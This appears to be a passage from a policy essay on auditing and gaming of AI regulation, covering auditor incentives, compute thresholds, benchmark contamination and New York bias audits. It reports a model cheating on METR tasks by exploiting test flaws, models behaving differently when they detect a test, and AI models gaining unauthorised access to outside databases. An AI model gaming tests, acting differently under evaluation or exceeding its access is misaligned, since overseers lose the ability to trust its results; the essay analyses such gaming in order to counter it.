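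In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp gives a better reason to take private standards seriously. If it were enough for courts and existing agencies to deal with dangerous AI products after they cause harm, he argues, it would be hard to explain why so many private organisations write safety standards in advance for buildings, electrical goods and other products. These organisations can draw on specialists and revise a rule without waiting for a legislature. His argument supports having standards before an accident, but it doesn't settle who should pay for them, and the *Allied Tube* case involved exactly the kind of organisation he describes.

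### When a company pays its own auditor

When a company chooses the auditor that checks its compliance with a standard, the auditor has a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm expects to earn $10 million from a laboratory over the next five years, and a critical report would raise its chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points. The report would cost the firm $5 million on average. A misleadingly favourable report might carry only a 5% chance that someone discovers the truth and makes the firm pay $40 million in damages. That is an expected cost of $2 million, so leniency is cheaper. If outside checks raised the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected cost of leniency would rise to $8 million, which is more than the cost of an honest report.

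Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested changes of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) covers 473 industrial plants over two years. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid the private auditor who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

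1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants couldn't shop for a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
3. A separate technical team measured pollution again at a random sample of the plants, soon after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

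Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors chose them to make plants look compliant without attracting attention.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest people. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction compared with the normal differences between plants. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters.

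The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants under the new system received random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The accuracy bonus started later, but by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the other changes, so comparing the two years doesn't isolate the bonus's effect. A legislature that adopted only central payment couldn't count on an 80% improvement.

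The Gujarat reform would be harder to copy in AI. Two teams can measure emissions from the same chimney with the same instrument and compare results. They can also repeat an AI test that measures how often a model gives dangerous answers to a fixed set of prompts, but whether a company's safeguards are adequate is partly a matter of judgment. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that frontier testing has no settled science. Gujarat also had many plants and auditors to match at random, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. Auditors have a similar incentive to please clients in both cases, and it may be stronger in AI because each contract is worth much more.

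### The White House accord and two Californian bills

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of 2026 and said they would aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

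The accord includes none of the four changes made in Gujarat. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common or government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Each company can therefore hire an evaluator it likes, and if two companies publish good results, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were equally hard. The board committee may help a little, since the auditor reports to it as well as to the company's engineers. The committee would help more if it also chose the auditor and had the sole power to dismiss them.

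SB 813, a 2025 Californian bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that private organisations approved by the state certify AI developers. In an early version, a certified developer could use its certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury or damage to property. That would give developers more reason to seek a lenient certifier. The state could withdraw its approval from a certifier, but it would first have to notice that the work was poor. Assigning certifiers at random and repeating a sample of their tests would address both weaknesses.

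AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors register with a state agency, which would also accept reports of misconduct. Registration makes it harder for a disgraced auditor to start again unnoticed, but it doesn't change who chooses or pays the auditor. In Gujarat, the plants and auditors both benefited from false readings, so neither had a reason to report the other. A complaints system would therefore work best with repeat testing, which can find misconduct that nobody reports.

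A federal licence for verifiers, as the proposed FRONTIER Act envisages, would likewise depend on who assigns and pays them.

### Too few qualified verifiers

Any of these schemes needs people who can test the most capable models properly, and they are scarce. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this talent the scarcest resource for a new oversight body and says these people have increasingly moved to private companies. ETV Bharat reports that some people in the industry think even the federal government's testing centre lacks the expertise and money for the job. Demand is about to grow. The accord will need auditors, and Tam reports in *United States* that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside each frontier laboratory.

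A shortage of auditors hurts new companies more than established ones. Suppose six qualified teams can each finish three audits a year, for a total of 18, but companies need 24. After two years the backlog would be 12 audits, or eight months of work for all six teams. Established laboratories with long-term contracts could keep their places, while a newcomer would have to wait for the backlog to clear. If the newcomer spent $5 million a month and could not release its product without an audit, an eight-month wait would cost it $40 million. The Illinois audits need not cause such a wait, because they check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, not whether it may release a particular model.

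The shortage of experts also weakens independence, because the same few people end up in several roles. The reported candidates for scientific adviser to the Standards Authority include Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Barnes runs METR, which evaluates frontier models. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the federal testing centre. Both have obvious expertise, and the founding companies had not contacted everyone on their list. But if Barnes took the position and METR kept evaluating those companies' models, she would be advising on a standard that her own organisation applied.

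If the authority also certified auditors, its founders would influence how many auditors their future competitors could hire. Strict entry requirements could keep out incompetent auditors, but they could also lengthen the wait for an audit, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which was intended. A state could reduce this risk by certifying auditors itself and paying to train more of them. It could also let a company release a model provisionally if no auditor was free within, say, 60 days. That would protect newcomers from long waits, but during a shortage it would put untested models on the market, so legislators would have to limit it to models whose failure would do little damage.

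## Gaming the scope and thresholds of a rule

Even a well-paid and independent auditor examines only the companies and models that a rule covers, so a company that dislikes a rule may find it cheaper to stay outside it than to lobby over its wording or look for a lenient auditor. Some ways of staying outside are legitimate and others are illegal. Gaming falls between the two and means satisfying the letter or the measure of a standard while defeating its purpose. Companies that a rule covers can also game its tests and documents, but staying outside the rule avoids the tests altogether.

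### What counts as gaming

Suppose a law requires an audit of every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because legislators fear that such models could help people make biological weapons. A developer that exceeds the limit and reports a lower figure is breaking the law. A developer that builds a small translation tool instead is avoiding the law honestly, since it has given up the product that worried the legislators. Meta avoided regulation in the same way when it withheld some versions of Llama 3.2 from the EU. A university that trains a large model under a research exemption and keeps it in the laboratory is using the exemption in good faith.

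A developer would be gaming the rule if it kept a model's training compute just under 10^25 FLOP while the model gave the same help with weapons as one above that threshold. The developer would be obeying the law without reducing the danger.

A company might build a smaller model because it is cheaper to run, without thinking about the law at all. Whether it meant to escape the audit matters to a regulator who wants to punish it, but much less to someone drafting the law, because the threshold misses a dangerous model either way.

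Heavy fines don't remove the incentive to game. If an audit costs €300,000 and ignoring the law carries a 10% chance of a €15 million fine, breaking the law costs €1.5 million on average, so a sensible company complies. But if lawyers can redesign the product to fall outside the law for €50,000, the company saves €250,000 by hiring them. Doubling the fine would make violation less attractive but wouldn't change that saving.

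### Avoision and the EU AI Act

Legal scholars call conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion "avoision". In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) looked for ways companies could engage in avoision under the EU's AI Act. They listed a strategy only if it complied with the letter of the Act, ran against its intent and made economic sense for the company. They sorted the strategies by whether a company would exploit the Act's scope, exemptions or categories.

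A company can try to avoid duties under the Act by arguing that its product is not an AI system, which the Act defines as machine-based and designed to operate with some degree of autonomy. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might have an employee approve every ranking and argue that the software only gives advice. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so applicants would face much the same errors. Yew and colleagues compare this to seed producers that used radiation and chemicals to create crops resembling genetically modified ones when the EU began to regulate genetic modification. The comparison is imperfect because EU law deliberately exempted older methods of causing mutations.

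The argument about the employee looks weak under the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It would be stronger under California's final rules on automated decisions, which leave out software that only assists a person. California addressed this by defining the reviewer's role, which requires understanding the output, analysing it and having the authority to change the decision.

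An exemption can remove some or all of a company's duties. The Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and the exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A company could label a project as research while expecting to use its data or models in a product. Japan used a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify.

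A company can reduce its duties, though not eliminate them, by moving a product into a lighter category. Software that grades students is high-risk under the Act, while a general-purpose model has a shorter list of obligations. A company could therefore present its grading software as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. Chrysler did something comparable with a small vehicle it designed for 2001, which counted as a light truck and so faced less demanding environmental rules than a passenger car. The AI company would have trouble if it advertised to schools, because a system's intended purpose under the Act depends partly on its promotional material.

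These are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues wrote before most of the Act applied, and they say there was little documentation of avoision in response to it. Their closest example to an observed case is that some companies already describe their AI as general-purpose and also offer it for education, but that description may be accurate. The Commission sent developers its first requests for information in August 2026, and these could produce better evidence if they cover how companies classified their models.

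Courts may also reject some of these strategies. When users sued Google under Illinois's biometric privacy law, the company argued that the law did not apply because the conduct had taken place on remote servers. The judge refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. Yew and colleagues accept that court rulings could make parts of their list implausible. They also point out that loopholes sometimes lead to useful inventions, so legislatures may not want to close them all.

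### Why laws count training compute

Training compute is a measurable proxy for dangerous abilities, which legislators would prefer to regulate directly but nobody can quantify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for choosing it. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can restrict access to the chips. And compute is a number, which makes it easier to write into a law than the quality of an algorithm. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, so it knows in advance which duties will apply.

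The usual approximation is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, each roughly a short word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. For models that use only some of them at a time, the parameter count should include only those in use.

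| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 120 billion | 13.8 trillion | 9.94 × 10^24 | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes, and above the American states' 10^26 |

The two models with 120 billion parameters differ only in that one was trained on 8% less text. They would probably be almost equally capable and risky, yet only one is above the threshold. Any threshold treats similar cases near it differently, so the more important question is whether models far below the threshold can be as dangerous as those above it.

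### Where compute stops tracking risk

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the amount halved every year, an ability that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take 10^25 in 2026 and 5 × 10^24 in 2027, which is below the EU threshold. The law would then no longer cover the kind of model it was written for, even if no developer had gamed the threshold.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. A "teacher" model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. A "student" with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would use 1.8 × 10^24. Generating a trillion of those tokens with the teacher, at two operations per parameter per token, would add 8 × 10^23. A recital to the AI Act counts the compute used to generate training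 data, but the student's total would still be only about a quarter of the threshold. It would exceed the threshold only if the regulator also counted the teacher's training.

Yew and colleagues report that distilled models have performed nearly as well as larger ones on relevant benchmarks, though a distilled model may not inherit every dangerous ability of the original. Distillation therefore exposes a serious gap in the threshold. It is weak evidence of gaming, however, because most companies distil models to get small ones that are cheap to run.

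The total excludes compute used after training. A model can become more capable if it reasons longer before answering, or if its developer gives it tools and a memory. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds are still useful for identifying models that need a closer look but can't be the whole of a regulatory system. This seems right, because a developer that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP is worth watching, but a smaller run doesn't prove that a model is safe.

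A fixed threshold can also become too strict. The compute behind the largest models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari's paper on hardware. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold set at the frontier soon covers models well behind the frontier. A company may then have to assess the risks of a model that many competitors have already overtaken.

### What clusters below a threshold reveal

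Economists look for gaming by checking whether unusually many companies are just below a threshold. They estimate how many would be there without the rule and compare this with the actual number.

The best-known example is French labour law. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and report its employment contracts to the government every month, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to study how firms reacted.

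Firm sizes normally follow a power law, so the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. The slope that Garicano and colleagues estimated implies about 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. Instead, they found a bulge that began at around 46 employees and a sharp fall at 50. Firms also seemed to stop growing just below 50 employees. Of those with 49, 12% stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

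They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, with a range of 0.7% to 5.9% depending on how quickly they assumed output grows as a firm hires. The total loss was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These totals include what larger firms spend on complying, but leave out wider benefits such as lower public healthcare costs from fewer accidents. With flexible wages, the output lost because firms were the wrong size was only 0.02% of GDP, so a conspicuous cluster doesn't by itself mean that a threshold does much economic damage.

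The firms in the cluster may not actually have 49 employees. A reply from the French research institute IPP, *Do firms under-report their workforce at 49 employees?* (2022), found that the spike is in the number of employees that firms declare, not in the number they have. The legal headcount is hard to calculate and isn't public, and misreporting it appears to have few consequences for them. A working paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, likewise found the spike in employers' tax declarations but not in headcounts rebuilt from individual workers' social security records.

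Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting explained much, because the French state employed 2,190 inspectors and firms near the threshold also invested more per worker, a figure they had no reason to falsify. But a false headcount would distort that figure too. If a firm with 52 employees declares 49, its investment per worker looks 6% higher than it is. The same error would make firms just below the threshold look unusually productive, another pattern that Garicano and colleagues took as a sign of real changes in behaviour. The social security comparison is therefore the stronger evidence, and IPP concludes that it partly challenges the view that such thresholds hold back growth.

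A cluster can thus contain every kind of conduct that a legislator would want to tell apart. A firm that really stops hiring at 49 avoids the law honestly, one that hides three employees breaks it, and one that splits into two companies of 25 under the same owner is closer to gaming it. Garicano and colleagues found the break among independent firms too, so splitting can't be the whole explanation. But the break shrank when they counted each group's subsidiaries together, which suggests that some groups had split to stay under the threshold.

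This method will be hard to use on frontier AI because there are so few models. Suppose 20 models in a year are near a compute threshold, and three of them would normally be just below it. Finding five or more there would look suspicious, but it would happen by chance about one time in six.

Comparing declarations with independent records is more promising. Ansari notes in a paper on hardware that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. These records don't cover a developer's own data centres, though, and if a developer rented from several providers, each would have a record of only part of its use.

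Such a check would also be approximate. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at 40% of full speed, but only 9.1 × 10^24 at 35%. A regulator could use chip records to catch a developer that reported half its true compute, but not to determine whether a model within a few per cent of the threshold was above or below it.

### Closing the gaps

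Clearer wording is enough to close some loopholes. Yew and colleagues recommend stating that the AI Act still covers a system when a company adds a layer of human review or ordinary software to it. They also recommend that technical standards specify what a company must publish to qualify as open source, and how to count compute when training is spread over many devices. Where companies classify their own products, Yew and colleagues suggest that independent assessors check the risk assessment.

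A second criterion can make a rule harder or easier to avoid, depending on whether the law joins the two with "or" or "and". Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or used by more than 10 million people. It would cover a distilled model with 50 million users despite its low compute, but it would also cover a harmless spelling checker with 20 million users, which adds to compliance burden. With "and", a company can avoid the rule by staying below either threshold. SB 53 joins its compute and revenue thresholds this way for its heavier duties. This protects small companies, but it also lets a large developer avoid those duties by keeping its compute below the threshold.

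A regulator that can designate individual models, as the Commission can under the AI Act, can cover a model even if its training compute falls below the threshold. A developer that trimmed its training run to 9.9 × 10^24 floating-point operations would then gain nothing if the model was plainly as capable as those above the threshold. But honest developers can't calculate in advance whether the regulator will designate their models. The regulator also has to be able to judge a model's abilities for itself and withstand lobbying from the developer.

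Many tax laws contain a general anti-circumvention clause, which lets the authorities disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid a duty. In AI, such a clause would work well against a company that split one training project among three subsidiaries only to avoid a rule, but badly against distillation, because the company could truthfully say that it wanted a cheaper model. Legislators can deal with subsidiaries more simply by counting them as one company. SB 53 does this for revenue, including a developer's affiliates in its $500 million threshold.

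Thresholds also need updating, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number. The Commission can amend the EU threshold, but the Act contains no formula for when or by how much. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

A threshold meant to supervise only the few most advanced developers should rise as their training runs grow, but one meant to catch every model that could help someone make a weapon should fall as algorithms improve. No single number can do both, so the California report is right that policymakers should state the outcome they want before choosing a threshold. Each review also gives companies another chance to lobby for a weaker threshold, as some reportedly did while the EU was negotiating the Act.

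Another option is to set the threshold on the company instead of the model. For example, a rule could require every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research to publish a safety framework covering all its models, including distilled models and those it uses only internally. A developer would then gain nothing by keeping a model under a compute limit. A company threshold suits duties that concern the whole organisation, such as protecting whistleblowers or securing data centres. It is a poor guide to which models need expensive tests, since a large company may also make many harmless ones.

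Companies can also game revenue thresholds, but doing so can cost more than it saves. A developer with revenue of $520 million would have to give up $20 million in sales to avoid exceeding SB 53's $500 million threshold. If the heavier duties cost $1 million a year, this would be worthwhile only if those sales earned less than $1 million in profit. A threshold based on research spending would also cover a laboratory that is funded by investors and has little revenue, but the regulator would need rules on what counts as research and a way to check the company's accounts.

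## Passing the test without meeting its purpose

A developer that can't avoid a rule still has to pass its tests and file its documents, but it can do both without making anything safer. Even when everyone involved is honest, a test can stop measuring what its designers cared about, and better enforcement won't fix that.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

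Regressional Goodhart comes from luck. Suppose models average 70 on a safety test, and half of the variation in their scores reflects real differences in safety while half is chance. A model that scores 90 is 20 points above average, but only about half of that lead is probably real, so the best estimate of its true level is 80. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest variant to address, because anyone who knows how noisy a test is can make the same correction. But Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no choice of measure avoids the problem altogether.

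In extremal Goodhart, a proxy works in the ordinary range of scores but fails outside it. A chatbot that refuses 90% of dangerous requests is probably safer than one that refuses 60%. But a developer that trains for 100% may get a model that refuses every question about viruses, including a nurse's question about vaccines. The proxy can fail abruptly, which makes the failure hard to foresee.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the measure doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but rewarding a model for length produces longer answers that are no better. The same could happen with safety reports. If careful developers write 200 pages and careless ones write 20, a law that requires 200 pages will make the careless developers write longer reports without making them more careful.

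Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A developer that gathers likely test questions and trains its model on the answers does much the same. This is the variant that amounts to gaming, though a company can also exploit the other three on purpose.

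### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. In that test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory at a fixed schedule of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software monitored steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure. If these matched the test, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

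Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by using portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads. In their 2014 results, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Repeating the laboratory test, even many times, would not have revealed the discrepancy.

American law specifically banned "defeat devices" of this kind, so Volkswagen broke the law even though its cars passed the test. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. If an AI law required only that a model pass a certain test, a regulator would have weaker grounds to act against a developer that built a model to recognise the test, because that developer would have complied.

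### Benchmarks that stop measuring

Coding tests are the best-documented case in AI. They matter for safety because OpenAI uses such tests to track abilities covered by its safety framework. Until recently, one of the most widely used was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024. Each problem describes a fault in a real program, and a model passes if its repair satisfies hidden checks.

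OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. One check required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. Another tested fixes for three bugs, though the description asked for only one to be fixed.

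OpenAI audited only the problems its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That percentage represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models had also been trained on the answers. For certain tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A score well above 84% would therefore have been suspicious.

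That doesn't show that any developer cheated. The problems come from public code that many companies train on, so a model can learn the answers by accident. Deliberate tuning would produce the same high score. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need records showing whether the developer removed known test questions from its training data, and whether anyone collected them or wrote imitations. Test authors can help by putting a unique string of characters in their files, which makes the files easy to find and remove and leaves a developer that trained on them with little excuse.

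OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgment found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had checks so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, so the faults could raise a score as well as lower it.

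Naming a particular test in a law is risky. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for about five months, while EN 18286 took more than three years to go from request to legal effect. A standard that takes that long could easily require a test that experts have already abandoned.

A test can also mislead when companies choose which of their results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

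Choosing the best score from many versions can raise a company's result through luck alone. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions probably did differ in quality, so some of its gain may have been real. But a company that could submit only one version could not benefit in this way.

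The same companies also collected more data on what Arena users ask and prefer. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the total. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They see this as tuning to the Arena rather than general improvement.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Its main remedy, publishing every score, would apply to Cohere too. It would also suit a legal safety test. If a developer can have a model tested 27 times and report one result, the regulator needs to know about the other 26. None of the companies broke the Arena's rules, since its organisers allowed the private testing.

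### Models that cheat without instructions

A model can game a test even if its developer doesn't want it to. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes it half the time. In some attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In June 2026 METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

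METR did not regard these figures as robust, and its tasks are too short to measure very long horizons reliably, but the example still shows how much a scoring rule can matter. If a law imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under one scoring rule and far above the limit under the other. A developer that could choose the rule would have a reason to count cheating as failure, even though a safety regulator would want to know about a model's tendency to cheat. A standard should therefore fix the scoring rule in advance and require developers to report how often the model cheated.

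Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour during testing is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is an early test of what companies do when a law requires them to publish audits of AI. Under the law, employers that use software to rank or select job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

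The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to look for these documents as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other kinds of employer may behave differently.

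Those numbers don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer that posted no audit might not use the software at all, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply because the software doesn't "substantially assist" its decisions. It might also still be looking for an auditor, or have hidden an unfavourable report. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell from a missing document whether a company has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

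The published results were suspiciously good. Only 2% to 4% of the impact ratios were below 0.8 (the study's own figures differ slightly). Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If 100 employers commissioned audits, 50 got good results, and those 50 published along with two of the others, 96% of the published audits would look good.

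Employers had a financial reason to behave this way. The city's maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Publishing a bad ratio could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs much more.

Even an honest audit could miss a problem. The city's rules let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. An audit can also exclude data from certain periods if the summary discloses the exclusion.

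*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits and found that missing information about applicants could hide low ratios. In the earlier example, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and the software selected ten of them. If all 50 were women, the software selected 50 of 150 women, or 33%, and the true ratio was 0.67 instead of 0.8.

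Enforcement did little to correct any of this. In December 2025, New York State auditors found the city's system ineffective. They phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

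Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published an audit. The department was therefore checking companies that had at least tried to comply and overlooking those that had published nothing. It replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance if most complaints don't reach the department.

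The department accepted most of the state's recommendations but declined to look for violations beyond those reported in complaints. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells this type of audit, so it would gain from stricter enforcement, but the main findings come from the state.

Wright and colleagues recommend a central register of audits, a minimum impact ratio, and a definition based on what the software produces, so that an employer can't escape the rules by describing its procedures differently. I would be cautious only about the minimum ratio, because employers would aim for it.

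A register would help most if employers also had to file a signed statement when they believed the law did not apply to them. A missing document would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors could check a sample of the statements.

### Safety frameworks as a legal yardstick

Frontier AI laws rely on documents even more heavily. A company that has to follow its own safety framework writes both the standard and the report. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, SB 53 has requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

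A vague promise is easier to keep than a specific one. Suppose one developer promises 200 hours of testing by biologists before each release, and another promises "appropriate testing". If the first does 180 hours and the second does 20, the first has broken its promise and the second probably hasn't. The law can then punish the developer that tested nine times as much, which gives it a reason to promise only "appropriate testing" the next year.

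Publishing frameworks creates some pressure in the other direction, because customers and journalists can compare them. But a company can change its framework when a promise becomes inconvenient.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

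That is a reasonable argument about a pause by a single company, and Anthropic made the change openly, so it would be unfair to call it gaming. However, a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and strong competition creates that disadvantage. If a law had bound Anthropic to its own policy, the company could have rewritten the policy and complied with the new version. Banning such changes would probably lead companies to promise less from the start, so requiring them to publish each change with their reasons is a better compromise.

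SB 53's first year provides only limited evidence on whether this approach works. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) describes the law as a bargain in which California trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims.

The report concludes that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. Meanwhile, AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53's immediate aim is to produce evidence for later policy, so these incidents don't prove that it failed. But vague frameworks and incident reports that lack detail would defeat that aim.

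The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Its call for stronger checks doesn't obviously favour either company.

### Making tests and promises harder to game

A held-out test, whose questions the developer never sees, is the most direct defense against tuning. It also helps reveal tuning on other tests. If a model scores 95% on public questions and 70% on 200 new ones of equal difficulty, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard error of the second score is only about three points. The gap would suggest that the model had learned the public questions, but it would not show whether the developer intended this.

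Secret questions are expensive to write and don't stay secret forever. If the evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to record them. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for faults, and both SWE-bench audits found many faults in public ones. An evaluator could reduce these problems by using each set of questions for a limited time and then publishing it.

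Surprise checks address a different weakness. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model on Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard was the one available to customers. A regulator could buy access through an ordinary account and test the version customers get, as the West Virginia researchers tested cars on the road. Such checks come after release, so they can't prevent a first accident. They also work better for measurable behaviour, such as how often a model gives dangerous answers, than for the quality of a company's internal procedures.

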